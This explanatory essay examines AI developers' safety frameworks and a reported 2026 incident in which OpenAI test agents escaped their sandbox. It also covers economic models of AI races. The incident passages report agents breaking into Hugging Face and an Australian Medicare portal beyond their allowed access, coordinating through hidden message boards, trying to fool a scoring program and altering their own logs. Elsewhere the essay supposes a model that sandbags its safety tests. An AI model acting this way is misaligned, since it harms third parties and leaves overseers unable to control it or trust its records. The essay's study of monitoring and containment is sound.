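# When an AI developer's safety framework fails: international responses and the limits of what one company can do

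## What AI safety frameworks promise and how they fail

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that trains advanced AI models states which dangerous abilities it will look for in them and what it will do if it finds any. The company might add protections, withhold a model from release, or stop training it. People in the field call these companies developers or labs, and call the most capable general-purpose models of the day frontier models.

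Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework three months later. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

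Most of these commitments remain voluntary, though lawmakers have borrowed from them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on company frameworks. OpenAI now keeps two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the EU Act, while its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including the parts that go further than the law.

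### How a framework works

Both companies' frameworks have four steps. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would become seriously dangerous. It then tests its models for that ability and, if one reaches the threshold, must put safeguards in place. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, hold it back or stop work on it.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines Critical for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the defenders do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can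 plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests on an upcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It acted on that possibility without waiting for proof. Waiting would have left the model less protected in the meantime.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. This extra requirement makes sense because a model that can break into protected systems is dangerous even while it is on the developer's own computers. OpenAI then restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and set up monitors that read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team to risky actions.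 It also tightened protection of Astra's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the developer's filters or knowledge.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of research workloads were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first Critical model and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The fourth step can therefore lead to either release or delay.

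Anthropic has a threshold of a rather different sort, which concerns AI research itself. The worry is that models which speed up AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company treats the threshold as met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five.
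- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate they would without much help from AI, and the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

Anthropic uses "double" to mean two years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled year needs roughly an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to achieve that.

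No single test can settle whether a company has reached this point, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide it. In practice, the company made a judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, and judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment covered a single model and the prospectus statement was a forecast.

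Anthropic divides its safeguards into those it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. For automated research, the first group includes logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for suspicious conduct by employees or models, and publishing risk reports for outside review. Anthropic does not promise to meet the higher, industry-wide standard alone. That standard would require a developer to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by misusing the model or stealing its weights.

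On 30 November, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also recently paused general release of new frontier models. Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step that was not prompted by a safety incident.

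Management has the final say at both companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. A risk report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. Each company therefore sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges its own safeguards and makes the decision, all while having a product to sell.

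### Four kinds of failure

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help make a nerve agent. The model recognises that it is being tested, answers badly and passes as harmless. Three months after release, a customer finds that it does have this ability. Because the tests missed the danger, none of the framework's later steps started. Bengio and colleagues consider this a growing problem because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

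Frameworks can also fail for more mundane reasons. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged that the resulting risk was low. By February 2026 it was conceding that its staff found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the AI research threshold then in force, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

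An outside review suggests that this difficulty was real. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two sets of experts read much the same evidence differently, though this is far from proof that Anthropic missed a crossing.

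A developer can correct this kind of failure alone if it knows about it. It can write better tests, test the model again, and withdraw it from its servers. Outsiders help mainly by detecting the failure. They include groups like METR and the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to test advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra.

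In other cases the tests work but the safeguard fails. This matters more with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, because they can cause harm through their actions as well as their text. Suppose a developer gives an agent a hacking exercise inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of its computer system. The agent finds a gap, reaches the internet and breaks into a hospital's records. The developer can shut down the agent and fix the sandbox on its own, but it cannot repair the hospital's system or, if a copy of the model's weights has got out, recall that copy.

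OpenAI drew a similar lesson after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and now advises against relying on sandboxing alone. Better safeguards cost money, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Anthropic also doesn't claim that its protections against chemical and biological misuse will always hold, since attackers keep adapting.

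Burdens like these give a company a reason to weaken the commitment itself. For example, a developer might promise to let an outside laboratory test every new model for a month before launch. If a rival then announced a launch date, the developer could change its framework to require the month of testing only "where practicable" and launch sooner without violating it.

AI developers often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy has been through nine versions since 2023, five of them in about the first seven months of 2026, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August. Many of the changes are harmless or beneficial. One of Anthropic's updates this year gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Others loosen requirements. After finishing a round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended the interval between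 rounds from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, a revision it called minor. In February 2026, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported, it dropped its promise to stop work on a dangerous model even if a competitor had already released a comparable one.

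A weakened commitment is the easiest failure to reverse on paper, because the company can restore the original text, but the pressure from a rival's launch date remains. Under Anthropic's own rules, the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Outsiders can therefore see when a commitment is weakened, but these rules give the public no power to prevent it.

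The remaining failure can occur even when the developer's own framework has no fault. Suppose one company finds that its new model can break into power grids, so it secures the model and does not release it, as promised. Six months later, a company in another country with no comparable framework trains an equally capable model and releases it as an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Criminals download it and use it to take down a grid, even though the first company kept every promise. The first company can do almost nothing about this alone, and once enough people have copies, the second company cannot do much either.

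A rival's lack of safeguards can also weaken the commitments of developers that have a framework. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its policy, that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. There is a case for such clauses, because a careful company that stops competing also loses its ability to do safety research on the newest models. But they make each framework only about as strong as rivals' safeguards, and a company under commercial pressure decides for itself whether those safeguards are comparable.

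### Do voluntary frameworks work?

There is little evidence about how well safety frameworks work. Bengio and colleagues report that industry commitments have expanded, that most risk management initiatives are still voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. These findings describe adoption rather than effectiveness. Twelve companies with a framework could all be safer for it, or could have written down what they would have done anyway, and counting frameworks doesn't show which. Their finding on testing does concern effectiveness, and it is discouraging, because a framework whose tests miss a danger will not trigger its safeguards. In a foreword to the same volume, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called global risk management frameworks "still immature" and pointed to significant gaps in the evidence.

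Bengio and colleagues, who make no recommendation of their own, also describe why governments find it hard to act on this. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they legislate early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

The survey came out in February 2026, and events since then have provided evidence both for and against the frameworks. Astra is probably the best case in their favour, because a threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance led it to pause work on a valuable model weeks before release. Yet OpenAI had the same framework in July, and it did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic credits its own policy with forcing it to do safety work that it would otherwise have struggled to prioritise, which is plausible, but the company is judging its own policy.

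Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the two companies, no longer argues for relying on voluntary policies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI improves itself. A law that slowed his competitors might also suit Anthropic. But while a developer can fix some failures itself, by rewriting its tests or repairing its sandbox, others need someone else to act, because changing its own framework won't bind a rival or recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

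## What a developer can contain by itself

A developer that discovers a failure can stop training the model, shut down agents on its own servers, withdraw customers' access, patch software, investigate, and warn the people affected, all without anyone's permission. How much these steps achieve depends largely on where the harm is. OpenAI had to try most of them after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

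### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in

At the time, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and intended the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the scoring program instead. METR believes they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. The effort was wasted because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the check they were trying to fool was not part of the company's version of the test.

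Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level control over parts of its infrastructure. Hugging Face was the first to notice. By 16 July, when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the affected credentials and told the police, but it still did not know whose AI had attacked it.

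OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert went off about other activity by its agents, this time inside OpenAI's own network. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of the credentials. This is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

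A developer's control over its own servers is of little use if the people who can stop a test don't know that they should. OpenAI had earlier chances to discover what its agents were doing. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software service. They took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's August technical report states that the leaders handling that incident were not aware of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

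### Stopping the model

A developer can stop training without outside help. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage, along with models derived from it. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models. OpenAI had good reason to look at training, because it found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model.

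But the company has to know which models share the problem. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model from the same family as Astra found tools that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access inside OpenAI, so stopping only the model behind the earlier agents would not have been enough. Halting training keeps a model from becoming more capable but does nothing about the copy that already exists.

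To deal with that copy, the developer has to shut down the agents using it, which it can do if they run on its own computers and it can find them all. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down the whole family of research models and locked away the weights. On 29 July they found another version still in use, so it took OpenAI nine days to find everything on its own premises, with the whole company mobilised.

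If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a tool to halt tests across all its systems at once. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved the monitor using lessons from this incident, so detecting the same incident is a weak test. An alert also may not be enough, since the one on 27 June did reach somebody.

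Withdrawing access matters when a customer uses the model to do harm. OpenAI did not need to withdraw anyone's access in July because the agents were its own. If a criminal opened an account under a false name and used a model to attack a hospital, the developer could close the account within minutes, if it could identify it. The criminal might then open another account or switch to another company's model. If a cloud company resold the model, it would also have to cut off its own customers.

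The developer could go further and withdraw the model from everyone, but the hospital's security staff might be using it too. Hugging Face's staff had a similar problem when they tried to analyse the attack with models from commercial providers. Safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell defenders from attackers, so the staff used a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines instead. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access to its models' cyber abilities.

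OpenAI also encrypted the research model and moved it to restricted storage, which works if OpenAI knows where every copy is. To stop a stolen copy on a rented server abroad, OpenAI would have had to ask the server's owner or that country's police to act. Copies of an open-weight model might be on thousands of such servers, and there would be no list of them.

### Repairing other people's computers

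OpenAI could patch its own network, and did so mostly by cutting off routes to the internet. However, some of the flaws its agents had exploited were in software made by another company, JFrog. Only JFrog could fix that software, and every organisation using it then had to install the update. OpenAI reported the flaws and helped check the fixes. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) cites JFrog's release notes, which credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws.

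Patching also tends to lag behind, because developers can only patch flaws that someone has found, and these models were good at finding new ones. OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw on 6 July, after the takeover of its internal service, and blocked that route on its own systems. Two days later the agents were back on the internet by another route.

Hugging Face had to repair the damage to its own systems. The agents had also used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal as a base for the attack, and stored files in someone's account on another platform. OpenAI (2026) counted four accounts on four services connected with the break-in. It could tell the owners of those services, and it arranged to remove some of the files, but it had no right to enter their systems and clean up without permission. Agents had also copied some private data into public datasets, and deleting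 those datasets would not remove any copies people had already downloaded.

Other developers have this problem too. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind. That claim is doubtful, since OpenAI's agents were using other people's Hugging Face credentials that same month. METR says that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

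Containment is harder when a developer hires an outside contractor to run its tests. Suppose two rival developers use the same contractor, and its test environment has a gap that lets agents reach real companies. Either developer can cancel its own tests as soon as it finds out, but only the contractor can close the gap, and only it knows who else is exposed. If the contractor keeps quiet, perhaps because its contracts require confidentiality, the two developers could have the same accident a month apart.

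### Investigating with half the evidence

After the break-in, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's account as the victim's view and says OpenAI later supplied what Hugging Face could not have known. From a log of more than 17,000 events on its systems, Hugging Face could tell what the attacker did, but not its identity or goal. OpenAI had the agents' commands and written reasoning. Credentials that both companies had found connected the two investigations.

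A developer can therefore investigate its own half alone if the records are intact. Here they mostly were, and METR estimates that it had records of a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the message board. The agents had worked hard to find ways to alter their own records, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they succeeded in places, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the cases METR found were small experiments. It found no sign that agents had deleted logs after the fact, though it could not rule this out.

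Independent scrutiny depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand transcripts. Their only payment was about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose which dates and questions they could examine, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

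The limits on scope seem more important. The investigators asked what the agents had done and why, but did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network, or how OpenAI had handled its investigation. A victim would presumably also want to know why nobody at OpenAI had stopped the agents in June. The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR did not notice the model lying about the agents in the attack, but was not confident that it would have noticed such lies.

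If METR treated a company harshly, other companies might not invite investigators in after their own accidents. METR says this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes would work. These would need deep access and could take weeks or months. A developer can allow such an investigation without anyone else's agreement, but Hugging Face could not have forced OpenAI to allow one.

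### Warning the victim: Medicare

In an internal test on 18 June 2026, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reported that three other Australian agencies might also have been affected.

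Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while reviewing old agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 30 days after discovering the breach and 84 days after it happened.

Australia was responsible for part of the remaining delay, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI sent its warning to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours, until the agency's daily check. The agency confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

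ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying that it spent the 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". This deserves some sympathy, because the review covered billions of runs and a government would soon ignore a company that warned it about every odd-looking log entry. But OpenAI could have sent a provisional warning and corrected it later. The portal was still vulnerable in September, so anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it while OpenAI was checking.

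OpenAI told Hugging Face about its involvement on the day it made the connection. Hugging Face was already investigating, had people on hand who understood the evidence, and knew OpenAI as a customer. In Australia, by contrast, nobody was looking for the breach, and prime minister Anthony Albanese wanted to know why the government's systems had missed it as well as why OpenAI had been so slow. A developer controls only whether it finds the harm, knows whom to call and calls promptly. For the warning to work, somebody at the other end also has to read it and be able to fix the problem.

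A developer does not control the legal consequences either. The Australian government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime, since Australian law prohibits computer intrusion. Even if OpenAI apologised, patched and cooperated, Australia would still decide whether to prosecute. The prospect of prosecution might also make a company more careful about what it discloses, which is a problem when the victim needs its records. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its own computer crime law.

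### How long withholding a capability helps

OpenAI can withhold its research model indefinitely, but it cannot prevent others from developing the same abilities, and it expects many outside models, including open ones, to reach a comparable level soon. Withholding a dangerous model therefore gives software companies some time to fix flaws and possible victims some time to install the fixes.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. An earlier Epoch AI estimate had put the lag at three months and the gap at around 7 points.

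A four-month lag after the Hugging Face attack would mean that anyone could download a model of similar ability from about mid-November 2026. That might be enough time for JFrog to fix its product, but it is less likely to be enough for a hospital that updates its computers once a year.

This is only a rough guide, because an average over general ability is weak evidence about any particular danger. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities, which would move the date to January or February 2027. The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be closer to eight months and the date would be in March. But the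 analysis also notes that people often test open models through outside hosting companies, and if these companies run the models badly, the gap will look larger than it is.

These lags measure how old a closed model is by the time an open one matches it, not how far ahead the best closed model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, then the leading closed model, scored 60. Open developers might catch up with it in 3.4 months or take much longer. Projecting any of these lags forward assumes that they stay the same.

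The average has two further weaknesses for a developer deciding whether to withhold something. It is based on models that outsiders can test, so it leaves out the time a model spends inside the company before release. It also hides the differences between open models, and one unusually strong release would end the protection early, however weak the others were.

However, someone who downloaded the weights of an equally able model would have to pay for computing power rather than use OpenAI's. The July attack involved hundreds of agents working for days with an exceptionally large amount of computing power. Many criminals could not afford an attack on that scale, though a government probably could.

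### Could companies manage alone next time?

The companies responded to this incident without any international body's involvement, so it might seem an odd basis for involving other governments. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and repaired its systems within days, and OpenAI found the connection four days after the public disclosure. The two companies matched their stolen credentials within a day, and a committee of states probably wouldn't have done it faster. JFrog fixed its software. According to the forensic account that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests they were trying to pass.

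I think this is right about the repairs. Engineers with access to the machines should make them, and an international body that came between the engineers and the machines would be a nuisance. But the good outcome also depended on circumstances that a future victim might not have.

Hugging Face was an unusually capable victim. It had AI monitoring its systems, staff who responded around the clock, and the equipment to run its own large model for the investigation. Services Australia also had a round-the-clock security centre, but it did not notice the Medicare agent in its portal. Nobody stopped the agent from getting its data, and OpenAI came across the record nearly two months later. A small clinic would probably have done no better than Services Australia.

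The agents were also only trying to pass a test, and had no particular reason to destroy Hugging Face's data or hold it to ransom once they were inside. People who deliberately used a similar model might have reason to do both. The defenders had some luck too. METR found that a large share of the agents in two batches stopped early on 12 July, the day after activity peaked, and does not know why. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face might have had to deal with the intrusion for much longer.

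Finally, the agents were running on servers that belonged to a company willing to admit it. OpenAI could turn them off, and it shared what it knew with Hugging Face. Schneier thinks that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been "an international crisis". The technical facts could have been identical. But if the Chinese company had denied everything, or its government had forbidden it to hand over the records, Hugging Face could not have inspected the servers, and Washington would have had to decide from incomplete evidence whether this was an accident or an attack.

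## Why one developer's restraint does little while rivals continue

Suppose three companies are training similar models, and one discovers that its agents keep escaping from their sandbox. A proper repair would take six months. If the company waits, it may lose customers to the other two, which are still training. If it carries on, it keeps the commercial gain and bears only part of the added danger, because any disaster its model causes would also harm its rivals and people who have never used AI. The other two have the same incentive, so all three may go faster than any of them would like.

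*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), is an early mathematical model of this problem. It showed how the value of being first to build advanced AI can weaken a developer's incentive to be safe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much one company achieves by slowing down while its rivals carry on.

### How the danger adds up

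Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses a fixed research share, the portion of its computing power it uses to make models more capable. With three equal companies, the period lasts 18 months if each chooses a research share of 50% and devotes 5% of its computing power to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Halving the research share to 25% extends the period only to about 22 months, because computing power keeps growing and a slower company has more of it at each later stage.

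The danger is that a company loses control of its AI or the AI fails catastrophically. Some of this danger comes from using a powerful model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both. In the baseline, a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Slowing down allows more safety research before the next model, but it also keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. On Gan's numbers, the benefit of the extra research outweighs the danger of the longer use.

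The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs each month, if none has happened yet. Adding up the months gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year makes H equal to 0.12 and P about 11%. P is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if a catastrophe hasn't already happened. The difference between H and P grows as H increases. In Gan's baseline, H is ln 4, or about 1.39, and P is 75%.

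Each of the three companies contributes a third of H, about 0.46, which gives it a 63% chance of getting through the period without causing a catastrophe. Everyone is safe only if all three avoid causing one, and the chance of that is 0.63 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 25%.

Now suppose one company shuts down, which removes its hazard completely, and the others change nothing. The chance of safety rises to 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%, so the probability of catastrophe is still about 60%. This is arithmetic on the baseline rather than a result from the paper, and it overstates the effect of one company's restraint, because a careful company would normally slow down rather than shut down.

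One company can remove a larger share of the risk when the total risk is smaller. If the three companies together began with a 25% chance of catastrophe, the same calculation shows that the company's exit would lower it to about 17%. That is a reduction of nearly a third, compared with a fifth in the baseline.

### What a company loses by waiting

In Gan's model, if there is no catastrophe, each company ends up with a business of equal value, and one also wins commercial leadership, which is worth three times as much as that business. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins leadership 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

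If one company alone delays by a month, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because later money is worth less, and roughly another 2.5% because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. In return, it reduces only its own third of the danger. The delay therefore benefits the company only if the same delay by all three companies would lower H by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 0.083.

If all three companies delay together, their chances of winning the prize don't change. The only loss is the 0.25%, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers H by 0.0025. For a company to accept a month's delay alone, the delay must therefore lower H by about 33 times as much as it would need to under a rule that binds every competitor.

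Under the model's common rule, all three companies adopt the single research share that would be best for them jointly. That share is 0.06%, which is close to a halt. The takeoff period would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. But if the companies would accept at most 12 months of delay, the best common share is 7.7%, and the probability of catastrophe is still 47%.

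Gan then holds one company to a lower research share and lets the other two choose theirs:

| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one company restrained | Catastrophe probability, all three restrained | Part of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
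| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

When one company nearly stops, its rivals slow from 50% to 35%. This seems to be because each rival is now more likely to win anyway, so it gains less from getting further ahead. Their slowing reduces the danger only slightly. If they had stayed at 50%, the probability would have been about 61%, around four percentage points higher.

Rivals might not slow down at all when one developer holds back. Gan finds that, in a race between three companies, a small amount of restraint by one leads the others to slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each company's business, and to speed up if it is worth less. In the baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times as much.

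The number of competitors also matters. Each company chooses a research share of 11% when there are two companies and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. This assumes that the same total danger is divided among more companies. If each new company adds its own danger instead, companies can respond by slowing down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

More safety research does not solve the problem either, because companies offset part of it by going faster. If all companies had to put 25% of their computing power into safety, they would raise the share they use for research to 75%, and the risk would fall only to 53.6%. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the voluntary White House Accord, which has audits but no speed limit, to slow the race.

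In an ideal case that Gan describes, the race would slow to the pace of the common rule if every company immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would make everyone's models more dangerous. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

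### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75% are illustrative judgements, not measurements, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured the value of a month's lead either. Gan assumes that racing companies choose a 50% research share, then sets the value of a lead to produce that choice. The model therefore can't be evidence that real companies race this hard.

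With some inputs, no value of a lead will produce the 50% share:

- The takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- The probability after a 12-month safety pause is above about 49% (the baseline is 40%).
- More than about 79% of the hazard comes from having dangerous models in use rather than from training stronger ones (the baseline is half).

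Companies may still race in these cases. When Gan keeps the baseline value of a lead and shortens the takeoff period to 9 or 12 months, the companies race at 95%. When the danger is below 11.8%, their impatience and the shared danger push them past 50% without any prize.

That second limit is a problem because surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. Gan argues that the model's figure should be higher than these general estimates because it applies only if a fast takeoff happens. At 25%, the paper's lower case, a common rule still reduces the risk to 3.8%, but there is much less risk to remove.

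Other economists' models differ on when companies race. In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), which Gan summarises, two firms can race forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

The companies in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. Real companies can watch a rival pause and then decide what to do, which might make restraint more or less useful.

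### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people respond to a rival's moves. Each participant played the role of a company racing against one other person's company. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

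In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

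A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance rose with how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game. In the 60% version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, but people did not. The researchers also expected people's general taste for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to be related to how often they chose Unsafe, but found no such relationship. They later added a 10% version, in which players behaved somewhat differently from the other two groups. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference. Its discussion describes less Unsafe play at high risk, while a figure caption describes the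 opposite.

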